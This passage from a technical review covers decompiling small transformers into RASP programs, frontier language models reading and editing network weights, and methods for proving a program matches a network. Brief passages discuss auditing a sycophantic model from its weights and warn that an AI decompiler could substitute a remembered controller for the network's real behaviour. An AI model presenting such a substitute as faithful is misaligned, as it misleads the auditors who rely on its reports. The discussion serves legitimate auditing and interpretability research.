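Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They count a network as generalizing if it gets at least 90 percent of the inputs between 101 and 150 tokens entirely right. They count decompilation as successful if some program matches the network on at least 90 percent of inputs of up to 150 tokens, and they report the shortest such program.

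On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized, and a generalizing network could be decompiled for each. These tasks were finding the most frequent character, the majority bit, and the majority bits of three interleaved strings; sorting; counting from one number to another; and three kinds of copying. No network generalized on parity, binary addition or copying strings with many repeats, and the networks that came closest could not be decompiled.

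The researchers also included other networks for some of these tasks, as well as snapshots from two training runs. Of the 31 networks and snapshots, 13 generalized, and decompilation succeeded on exactly those 13. The other 18 are not all independent, because 10 of them are snapshots from the same two runs.

The results on 17 formal languages were more mixed. Networks generalized on 14 of them, and decompilation succeeded on 9 of the 14 and on none of the other three. Some of the successes were very easy. For the language that contains only strings of 1s, the program outputs the same scores at every position. In two others, the current symbol alone determines what can come next, so the program is a small lookup table without attention.

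### Copying a string

In code, the main lines of the program for copying strings without repeated symbols (the one that copied "cab" earlier) amount to this:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

Here `q` is the variable used as the query, `k` is the variable used as the key, and `op` is the matrix that compares them. The first two lines label each position with the token before it. Suppose the network has to copy "dog" and has already written "do":

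| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | d | o | g | separator | d | o |
| Previous token (`a1`) | – | start | d | o | g | separator | d |

At position 7 the current token is "o". The second selector selects the position labeled "o", which is position 4, and copies the "g" from there. After the "g", the matching position contains the separator instead of a letter, and a constant favoring the end marker then determines the output. A separate rule for special tokens makes the program start with the first letter.

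An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in language models in 2022. The network that Friedman and colleagues designed for easy conversion used the same two steps, but here ordinary training produced them. Theorists had also predicted this program for this task.

The program can't handle repeats. In "noon", two positions have the label "o", one containing "o" and the other "n". The second selector weights them equally, so the program can't choose between them. This fits the conjecture, because the network trained to copy strings with many repeats got none of the longest inputs right.

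A related task allows repeated symbols but not repeated pairs, so "noon" is a valid input. A network can solve it by matching the last two symbols. After 3,300 training steps, one network did this with two selectors, one for the current symbol and one for the symbol before it. Their scores add up, so a position that matches both gets the most attention. Later in training, the network had switched to a more complicated method, in which an MLP combines three neighboring symbols into a single variable with a slot for every possible triple, but its accuracy had barely changed. A network can therefore generalize without keeping the simplest program it has learned.

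The finished program for copying without repeats solved the task on practically every test string but matched the network on only 94 percent. Each string has only one correct copy, and the network scored at least 99 percent in every length range, so the program and the network should have agreed more often. The tests may have used different samples.

### Brackets up to four deep

For nested brackets, the network has to predict which symbols could come next: another "a", a "b", or the end marker. The program for brackets up to four deep has only four lines:

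```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it attends to everything equally, and `a1` contains the share of tokens so far that are start markers, a's and b's. The second line is the network's MLP. Huang and colleagues did not find a primitive for it, but from its responses to sample inputs they concluded that it applies three rules:

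- "a" is allowed if the share of a's minus the share of b's is less than 4 times the share of start markers.
- "b" is allowed if there are more a's than b's.
- The string can end if there are equally many a's and b's.

The first rule works because there is always exactly one start marker. After $n$ tokens its share is $1/n$, so comparing the difference in shares with $4/n$ is the same as comparing the difference in counts with 4. Tracr uses the start token as a reference for counting in much the same way. On the input "a a b", the program does the following:

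| Input so far | Share of start | Share of a | Share of b | a minus b | 4 × start | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | a, end |
| start a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | a, b |
| start a a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | a, b |
| start a a b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |

After "a a a a", the difference and the limit are both 4/5, so the program no longer allows an "a".

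This is simpler than the C-RASP program that Yang and colleagues give for the same language, which has to check the depth at every position. The decompiled program checks only the current totals. For the invalid input "b a", for example, the totals would be equal and the program would allow the string to end. Huang and colleagues trained and tested the network only on valid strings, so the program's match accuracy of 99 percent doesn't show whether the network would make the same mistake.

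The networks for other depths learned messier versions. The one for depth 2 gives a's and b's different weights when it averages them, and corrects for this later. It still got every test string right, but Huang and colleagues note that such unequal weights may eventually cause errors if input length is unlimited. The program for depth 12 has 14 lines and two MLPs. After a single "a", the first MLP lowers the score for another "a", even though another is allowed, and the second MLP raises it again.

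### Do the networks really use these programs?

Huang and colleagues call their results the most direct evidence so far that transformers which generalize often implement simple RASP programs. Each line of these programs comes from particular weights, which makes them better evidence about how a network works than TREPAN's trees or code written by a language model. But pruning finds a program sufficient to reproduce the behavior, and a network could contain several. They checked this by pruning each network several times with different values of $\lambda$. For 10 of 21 networks, every run that reached 90 percent gave the same program. For 17 of the 21, the set of connections each run kept either contained the published program's set or was contained in it. For the other four, this was not true of at least one run.

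The choice of networks also favored success. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained networks with all 108 combinations of their settings and kept the one that generalized best. This is reasonable for testing whether such programs ever occur, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. They later trained 10 networks from different random starting points for each of the eight tasks, using the same settings each time.

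| Task | Generalized | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows support the claim best. All 20 networks generalized, and those trained on the same task all decompiled to the same program, even though pruning had left different sets of heads and MLPs. For counting, only one network in ten generalized. The match between generalizing and being decompilable also has exceptions. At least three networks copied long strings correctly but could not be decompiled, and two networks for interleaved majorities could be decompiled although they didn't generalize.

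The 90 percent threshold, which the researchers say they chose by common sense, is stricter than it looks on tasks with long outputs. Because a match requires agreement at every position, 90 percent agreement on outputs of 100 tokens would mean about 99.9 percent agreement per token if errors were independent. But when the answer is a single token, the program could give a different answer on one input in ten and still pass. The threshold also applies before the primitives are added. In two of the published programs, primitives brought match accuracy below 90 percent, from 94 to 86 for counting and from 92 to 80 for interleaved majorities. (For both tasks, a program from another network stayed above 90.)

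The five formal languages that resisted are a more serious problem for the claim, because the networks got every test string right at all lengths:

- strings without three 0s in a row
- brackets up to three deep
- strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four
- repetitions of "abab"
- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0

A lack of short programs can't explain all of these failures. For brackets up to three deep, changing the 4 in the depth-4 program to a 3 would be enough, so the network must have either found another solution or implemented this one in a form that the method couldn't recover. According to theory, no C-RASP program exists for the last language, and Huang and colleagues point out that the failure to decompile is consistent with this. But the network still generalized on their tests, which they admit may have been too easy.

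All five networks failed at the step that replaces the changing divisors in layer normalization with constants, because no set of constants kept match accuracy at 90 percent or above. Practically every network that passed this step could then be decompiled. Failure to decompile therefore mostly shows that a network depends on layer normalization, which does not obviously mean that it has no simple algorithm. Huang and colleagues partly address this by pruning the failed networks with normal layer normalization left in place. Most of them still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that they were more complicated inside.

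Huang and colleagues regard the failure to decompile networks that don't generalize as a finding about transformers, not a fault in the method. They argue that such a network probably relies on heuristics that only work for short inputs, so we shouldn't expect it to contain a short RASP program. This is plausible but hard to test with a method built to find short RASP programs. The test was also harder for these networks, because a program had to match their erratic answers on long inputs as well as their correct answers on short ones.

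The researchers therefore took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and tried to match them only up to length 50. Three of them could then be decompiled, so their earlier failures came from the long inputs, not from how they handled short ones. The other three still had match accuracies near zero once their layer normalization was made linear. These three solve short inputs almost perfectly in a way that the method can't express, which supports the researchers' view.

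The method also requires absolute position encodings, like GPT-2's, which add a separate vector for each position. The four selectors depend on this because they come from multiplying out a sum of a token vector and a position vector. Most current language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues reply that the theory of length generalization is best developed for absolute encodings, that much interpretability research has also used GPT-2, and that many of their programs don't use positions at all. The last point suggests that the programs based on counting could carry over to other encodings, but Huang and colleagues haven't tried this. In their conference talk, they said that a whole language model probably can't become a short RASP program, though parts of one might.

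The method's biggest weakness for auditing is that it works best on networks that already perform well, while an auditor would most like to know why a network fails on unfamiliar inputs. The programs for the three networks that could be decompiled on short inputs can't explain these failures, because they leave out layer normalization's changing divisor. That divisor starts to matter on longer inputs, where the networks go wrong, so the programs no longer match the networks there.

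## Asking frontier language models to read raw weights

Kabra and colleagues had to train a language model before it could multiply a small network's matrices. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave the weights of various networks to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, without training it first. They asked it in plain language what a network did, how to repair it, or what weights a new network should have. They call this weight-space programming. Astra also writes good Python, so a model like it might be able to read a network's weights and write out the program.

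The eight experiments in their post, published on November 2, used two set-ups. In some, Astra received the weights as text and had to answer in one reply, without running code. In others, including all those on language models, it could analyze the weights with Python, and in several of these it could also run the network. Honnibal (2026) argues in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that their post presents two unrelated techniques as one. Reading a printed list of numbers is an unusual skill, whereas engineers routinely write code to analyze weights.

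### Naming a game without tools

The simplest test used four networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Each has 17,253 weights, which the researchers printed with one line per input. Astra named all four games correctly, with one attempt per network and no list of possible games. It also identified whether each of three image generators draws circles, squares or triangles, but it sketched the shapes as outlines, while the generators draw them filled.

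The inputs made the games easier to identify. Each network sees a 10-by-10 grid with five inputs per cell, and the prompt labels these inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Every input $i$ has 32 weights leading to the first layer, and the length of this list,

$$\lVert w_i\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{u=1}^{32} w_{iu}^2},$$

is a rough measure of how much the network responds to that kind of object in that cell. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculated these lengths in three lines of Python and drew them as heat maps. In the Breakout network, the large values for the agent lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In the Pac-Man network, those for moving objects trace the maze. Goedecke thinks a person could recognize at least three of the four games from these pictures.

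It is still impressive that Astra found the patterns without running code. A related ability may explain how it did this. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the raw color values of an image without telling it the width or that the data was an image. Astra correctly guessed that the numbers showed a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

The task doesn't require a frontier model, however. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) ran the same prompts on a 17-gigabyte model. It correctly named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each and stating 72 to 88 percent confidence. It was still working on Freeway when Willison published the results.

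### The same questions with controls

Takehi and colleagues released complete logs, but they made only one to four attempts at most tests and reported few controls. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment but did not deposit them anywhere that would prove the date. Kundu usually allowed three to five attempts per network.

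Ten of the networks were untrained, to test whether Claude was guessing when it named a game. Claude recognized all 10 as untrained, often from the exact scale of their random starting weights. Kundu also tried reordering the hidden units, which leaves a network's function unchanged. This was a weak control because Claude mostly reads one input's weights at a time, and reordering the units only rearranges the numbers within each input's line.

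For the game test, Kundu replaced the labeled grid with the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude reliably named three of the four games.

| Game | Correct attempts |
|---|---|
| Pong | 5 of 5 |
| Freeway | 5 of 5 |
| Breakout | 4 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0 of 5 |

For Pong and Breakout, Claude first found the bytes with unusually large weights, then matched them to published maps of Atari memory that it remembered. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Kundu confirmed that Claude had found the right bytes. Claude also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man but remembered no map that matched them, and it most often guessed that the game was Breakout. Only finding the bytes is evidence that Claude can read weights.

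A test with four standard control problems shows more clearly how Claude answers when it doesn't recognize anything. Kundu added unused inputs and actions so that Claude could not identify the task from the network's size. The padded size accidentally matched that of LunarLander, a well-known landing game, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu then chose a new size, which happened to match another benchmark, and Claude named that one in 21 of 28 attempts.

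The other seven attempts were correct, and they were the only ones in which Claude noticed that some inputs might be unused. In one, Claude reasoned that an unused input gets no training signal, so its weights should keep their initial pattern. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and concluded that the task was Acrobot, which has six inputs.

### Finding attention heads with code

The best evidence that these models can read a learned mechanism comes from tests on small transformers that predict text one character at a time. Takehi and colleagues trained one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Roman letters. They removed the input and output layers, so nothing in the remaining roughly 7 million weights showed which character was which. Astra could analyze the weights with code but not run the network. It identified exactly the right copying heads (induction heads)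 in all three models and named the training language in all six attempts.

Kundu trained three similar models and gave Claude five attempts at each. Claude's list included the measured copying head in all 15 attempts. For the Python and English models it also named some heads that copied only weakly, but every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it left out.

A copying head depends on an earlier head that labels each position with the previous character. Elhage and colleagues' 2021 *Framework* paper shows how to detect such a connection from the weights. If $V_1$ determines what the earlier head writes, and $Q_2$ and $K_2$ are the later head's query and key matrices, the score is

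$$\frac{\lVert Q_2^{\top}K_2V_1\rVert}{\lVert Q_2^{\top}K_2\rVert\;\lVert V_1\rVert}.$$

A score well above that of random matrices suggests that where the later head attends depends on the earlier head's output. Claude used this kind of analysis in every attempt, although the prompt didn't suggest it. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Astra also used the published method, which makes it hard to argue that Astra's ability goes beyond what humans can do.

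Claude did much worse on the training language. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, so it was right only for the English model. It had the evidence to do better, because it measured a much larger effective vocabulary in the Python model than in the other two, but it explained this away. Maier reports that Astra, choosing among three candidates, had a confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. Claude was given no candidates, which may explain part of the difference.

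Kundu concludes that Claude reads structure it can recognize or construct, such as attention circuits and known control rules, and otherwise relies on what it expects. The image generators fit this pattern. Claude recognized squares and triangles in four of five attempts for each shape, but described every circle generator as drawing handwritten digits, which are very common training data for small image models.

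In an experiment resembling an audit, Astra had to identify which of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Astra failed all four times from the weights alone, but picked correctly for all three pairs once it could see where the heads attended on prompts it chose. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

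Given only the weights and the models' vocabulary, Claude was right in all six attempts, which covered three pairs of models. Having the vocabulary may have made the task easier. But the heads it blamed failed Kundu's test, which required them to attend much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic version. They might still help to copy the suggestion, which Kundu didn't test. When Claude could also see attention patterns, it named different heads, and these passed every time. An auditor who accepted the first explanation because the verdict was correct could have studied the wrong part of the model.

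### Stopping a language model's loops

The most widely reported experiment involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. When the model writes out its reasoning before answering, it often repeats itself until it reaches the 32,768-token limit. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics without gradient descent. Astra could use Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the total, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93 to 33 percent.

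There was only one run for each number of batches, and accuracy reached only 12.3 percent with 10 batches and 14.1 percent with 25. As a control, Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. That model's accuracy went from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent, so the method reduced looping and did not add mathematical ability.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, explain how the edit works. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction $d$ in the model's activations that is associated with looping. An MLP's output is a sum $\sum_j a_j w_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the vector that it writes. In each of two layers, Astra subtracted a multiple $c_j$ of $d$ from the vectors of 64 neurons, which changes the MLP's output by

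$$-\Bigl(\sum_j c_j a_j\Bigr)\,d.$$

The edit therefore pushes the activations away from looping by an amount that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues identify this as a form of activation steering, an established technique, and note that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. Goedecke would have tried a similar approach by hand. Honnibal agrees that a human engineer could do this, but says AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed.

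Kundu's prompt did not mention looping, but Claude discovered it the first time it ran the model. Its best edit raised accuracy from 6.7 to 58.1 percent by a different route. It made the word "Wait" less likely, made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, and multiplied all the scores for possible next tokens by 0.68. This multiplication has the same effect as changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature $T$, a token with score $z$ has a probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, and

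$$e^{sz/T} = e^{z/(T/s)}.$$

With $s = 0.68$, a temperature of 0.6 becomes about 0.88. (The change also strengthens a penalty on tokens that the model has already used.) Kundu measured how much of the gain came from this part alone:

| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Answers at the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Scores multiplied by 0.68 only | 20.9% | 52.2% | 79.0% |
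| Claude's full edit | 58.1% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

Claude's temperature change produced 14.2 of the 51.4 points gained on MATH-500 (28 percent) and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. In Claude's two other runs, it produced 32 and 35 percent of the mathematics gain. Astra's edits did not change the temperature.

Simpler remedies also work. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model scores 44 to 52 percent with long reasoning switched off, the default setting. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradient descent to adjust a small number of weights, which took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU. At the full token limit, the resulting models scored about 46 percent, and Astra's edit scored 52.1 percent in the same test. Combining the two kinds of edit gave 62.2 percent.

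Astra changed two middle layers, Claude changed the output, and Syed's edits mostly acted like constants added in the first three layers. All three repairs stopped much of the looping, so a successful repair is not good evidence that its maker has found the cause. Goedecke compares directly editing weights to altering a compiled program's binary, which is possible but usually worse than changing the source code and recompiling, the equivalent of training a neural network.

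### From correct answers to programs

Neither Takehi and colleagues nor Kundu asked a model to write out a trained network as a program and then measured how closely the program matched the network. Naming the game a network plays is much less informative than writing such a program. "Breakout" is correct whether the network plays well or misses every ball, and it doesn't specify where the network would move the paddle. Finding a copying head explains one important operation, but each character model has 24 heads as well as its MLPs.

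Kundu's repair experiments came closer to decompilation. In the game MountainCar, the car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so the car has to swing back and forth to build up speed. Kundu trained a network that pushed right at every step and never reached the top. Claude received the network's weights, the game's source code and a recording of one attempt, and correctly reported that the network always chose to push right. That amounts to a complete program, `return RIGHT`, but only because the network does so little.

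A second network kept its lander hovering above the moon instead of landing it. In all five attempts, Claude described the network as holding vertical speed near zero and barely responding to height. Kundu confirmed this by measuring the network's preference for firing the main engine. A one-unit change in vertical speed shifted this preference by 27.7, about 14 times as much as a one-unit change in height. The description is accurate, but a program would also need rules for tilt, sideways movement and the other engines.

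In nine of ten edits to repair these networks, Claude switched off the trained units and installed a standard controller from memory. For MountainCar, this controller pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. All five edited MountainCar networks reached the top at least 99.9 percent of the time.

That habit would be dangerous in a decompiler. A model that recognized MountainCar might present the standard controller as the network's program. That program would reach the top every time, while the network never does, so an auditor who tested the program only on the task would miss the fault. Kundu's language test suggests the risk is real, since Claude kept answering "English" even when its own measurements suggested a different answer.

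Language models have been more successful at turning programs into weights. Maier notes that Astra designed a Breakout program that predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then compiled it into a network. This network averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for one that the researchers had trained for 500 million steps, although Astra's networks for two other games scored below the trained ones. Without any test games, Claude wrote a Go network with 1.48 million weights, at most 2 percent of them nonzero. It beat three trained opponents, but they were weak. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, had Claude Fable 5.2 set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After 50 rounds of feedback, the network reached 88 to 91 percent accuracy with hand-designed templates and stroke detectors.

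In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, agents turned a Breakout network back into Python, but their task was easier because the network had been written in this way.

An agent that can run code has most of what it needs to try decompiling an ordinarily trained network. It can compute the matrix products that Huang and colleagues turn into selectors, and if it can also run the network, it can compare each draft program's outputs with the network's. The best test cases would be networks with known mistakes, because a program based on what the agent expected to find would not reproduce them. For example, the histogram network answers 6 for a row of seven 4s, but such a program would answer 7.

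## Checking that a program and a network compute the same function

Anyone who writes a program to reproduce a network must decide how much evidence is enough to conclude that the two compute the same function. The weakest check compares their outputs on a sample of inputs. A stronger one compares them on every input up to some size. A logic solver can go further and prove that they agree on every input in a region, and the strongest proofs cover inputs of every length.

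Whether a program and a network compute the same function depends on what counts as agreement. Networks produce a score for each possible answer, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) distinguishes between requiring two networks' scores to differ by at most some small amount and requiring only the same top answer. Neither requirement implies the other. Suppose a network gives answer A a score of 2.01 and answer B a score of 2.00, while a program gives them 2.00 and 2.01. The scores are within 0.01 of each other, but the top answers differ. If the program instead gave A 100 and B 0, the top answers would match but the scores would be far apart. Matching the top answer is usually enough for a network trained to sort, but the scores matter for a language model that uses them to pick its next token at random.

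### Sampled inputs

If a program and a network disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ independent random tests all show agreement is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest disagreement rate that the tests can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 tests without a disagreement, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent. This is reassuring for most purposes, but not for an auditor who is looking for rare faults. One of the histogram networks that Lee and colleagues trained gave wrong answers on 42 of 335,922 possible inputs. These were mistakes in the task, but the arithmetic would be the same for disagreements between a program and a network. The probability of missing all 42 in 1,000 uniformly random tests is

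$$\left(1-\frac{42}{335{,}922}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.88.$$

It would take about 24,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding one.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. For example, a network might produce wrong outputs only when its input begins with one particular sequence of ten symbols from an alphabet of six. About one in 60 million random inputs of ten or more symbols begins that way, so a million random tests would miss the fault 98 percent of the time, but someone who knew the sequence could trigger it at will.

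The test inputs must also be different from those used to select the program. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a GPT-2-sized model for small circuits that decide which closing quote or bracket comes next. A bracket circuit that was right on all 256 prompts used to select it was right on only 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit selected using all 512 of these prompts got 255 of another 256 right. A bracket circuit got a perfect score on 512 new prompts only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, and even that score is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.6 percent.

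### Every input up to a given length

Testing every input removes the uncertainty, and it requires no understanding of the program or the network. With six symbols, the number of inputs of up to $L$ symbols is

$$6 + 6^2 + \dots + 6^L = \frac{6^{L+1}-6}{5}.$$

| Maximum length | Number of inputs | Time at a million inputs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 335,922 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 72,559,410 | 73 seconds |
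| 20 | about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 139 years |

Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for many of the small networks that researchers have decompiled so far, if they limit the input length. It proves nothing about longer inputs, and it is infeasible for language models because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion inputs of just two tokens.

### Logic solvers

A solver can cover more inputs than anyone could list, because it works with constraints instead of individual cases. Lee and colleagues used a solver to search for inputs on which a network gives a wrong answer. To compare a program with a network, a researcher can use the solver to search for inputs on which their outputs differ. If it proves that none exist, the program and the network agree on every input in the region searched. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) introduced an encoding of this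 comparison for pairs of networks, but found that it scaled poorly.

The main obstacle is that each ReLU has two cases, for negative and positive inputs, so a network with $n$ ReLUs can split the problem into $2^n$ parts. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to postpone these splits and avoid most of them. They tested it on 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Trying every combination would mean about $10^{90}$ cases, but their solver proved, for example, that the networks never recommend a turn when the other aircraft is far enough away. Exhaustive testing could not have shown this, because the inputs are continuous quantities such as speed.

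Transformers are harder to encode because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and layer normalization divides by another such quantity. To get around this, Somani removed layer normalization, then replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that use only tokens and positions, and retrained only what those heads copy. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. In the resulting model, a three-connection circuit that runs through the other head chooses between single and double quotes. Somani proved that the circuit makes the same choice as a simple reference program on all 1,280 listed prompts, and that small changes to the final residual stream can't alter the choice.

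Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check the first claim. The second needed the solver because it covers infinitely many possible changes. Neither claim is about the original model. In that model, switching off the same two heads left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct, so the model had another way to choose the quote.

A solver can also show that a plausible program is wrong. In a smaller experiment, Somani's proposed program for quotes agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset. The solver then found a three-symbol input, a double quote between two exclamation marks, for which the circuit gave a single quote and the program gave a double quote.

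### Proofs for every length

Jiang and colleagues can sometimes prove that two C-RASP programs agree on inputs of every length. They translate both programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and give the result to a model checker, which tries to prove that a property holds in every possible run or to find a run that violates it.

Proofs that two programs agree on inputs of every length typically use induction. Suppose one program counts the a's and b's separately and checks whether the counts are equal, while another stores only the a count minus the b count and checks whether it is zero. Before the first symbol, both counts and the stored difference are zero. Each a adds one to the a count and to the stored difference, while each b adds one to the b count and subtracts one from the stored difference. The stored difference therefore always equals the a count minus the b count,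 so the programs agree however long the input is.

Jiang and colleagues used the checker to look for smaller programs equivalent to a given one. Whenever a candidate failed, they added the counterexample to the test cases and searched again. This worked for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit. No method can work for all C-RASP programs, because even whether a program accepts any string at all is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer that question for every program.

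These proofs are about pairs of programs, so they don't show whether either program matches a set of weights. The exact D-RASP translation could in principle connect a program to the weights, but it can run to millions of lines, and the checker can't handle its graded attention scores.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked directly with trained weights in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The obvious program for this task is `max(a, b, c, d)`, so a network's accuracy is also the rate at which its output matches the program's.

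The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy, so no proof can show that a typical one exactly matches the program. Gross and colleagues instead proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, and compared the proofs by how much arithmetic it takes to check them.

| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
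| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs depend on knowing how the networks work. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 50 gets nearly 500 times as much as a 45.

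In the input 10, 20, 50, 30, the largest number is 50. The last number, 30, is treated separately because the network makes its prediction at that position. The other two can only draw the head's attention away from 50. The head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of 10 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. If the network is right on simplified lists such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about $10^{36}$ lists of 20 numbers, but the work for this kind of proof grows only with the square of the list's length.

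If the network fails on one simplified list, the proof can't count any of the lists that depend on it, even if the network gets them right, so the proved accuracy falls to 95.31 percent.

The shortest proofs treat parts of the network separately and use the worst case for each. For example, the correct answer's lead over a wrong one might be the sum of two parts that both depend on the same input number.

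| Input number | Part 1 | Part 2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

The correct answer always leads by 3. But the worst value of each part is −2, so a proof that treats them separately can only establish a lead of at least −4, which doesn't show that the correct answer wins. The two worst cases never happen together, but treating the parts separately loses the information that would show this. Gross and colleagues recovered some of it by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. In the example, all of Part 2 would move, which gives the correct lead of 3. In their networks, this raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9 to 70.2 percent.

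A more basic problem is that small unexplained errors can have a very large worst-case total. The pattern "larger numbers get more attention" describes the matrix of attention scores very well, since it is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. But this matrix is a product of several others. Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and too loose to prove anything. Even in a simple sum, a hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but the worst case is 10. Over many layers, the worst cases also multiply.

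To rule out the worst case, a proof has to explain why the errors don't reinforce each other, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. If they are right, it would also be hard to prove that a pruned D-RASP program matches its network. Huang and colleagues could delete millions of lines because the deletions had little effect on the inputs they tried, but a proof would have to bound the combined effect of all those deletions on every input.

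Gross and colleagues also found that the proved accuracy was usually higher when a network was closer to the simple description of its attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks. However, low proved accuracy can result from a clumsy proof as well as from a poor explanation. As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes compact proofs and related work on circuits with provable guarantees as still confined to small models.

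### A certified copy of the weights

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports certificates for much larger models, including TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). BlockCert extracts a transformer one block at a time (a block is an attention layer and its MLP) and records how closely each extracted block reproduces the original. A version of TinyLlama assembled entirely from extracted blocks had a perplexity within 0.00006 of the original's, which was about 253.

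The extracted blocks contain the original weights, copied directly into a standard format, so they are trivial executable copies rather than decompiled programs. Andric attributes the remaining differences to numerical details of the software that runs the blocks, and says that working out what the weights mean still takes interpretive work.

The certificates are also weaker than proofs. Each one lists error measurements on a particular set of prompts, with digital fingerprints of the files so that others can repeat the measurements. TinyLlama's main test set had ten prompts with 251 tokens in total. Andric did prove a general theorem, using the proof checker Lean. If each extracted block $i$ is always within $\varepsilon_i$ of the original, and block $j$ can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor $L_j$, then the difference between the complete models is at most

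$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

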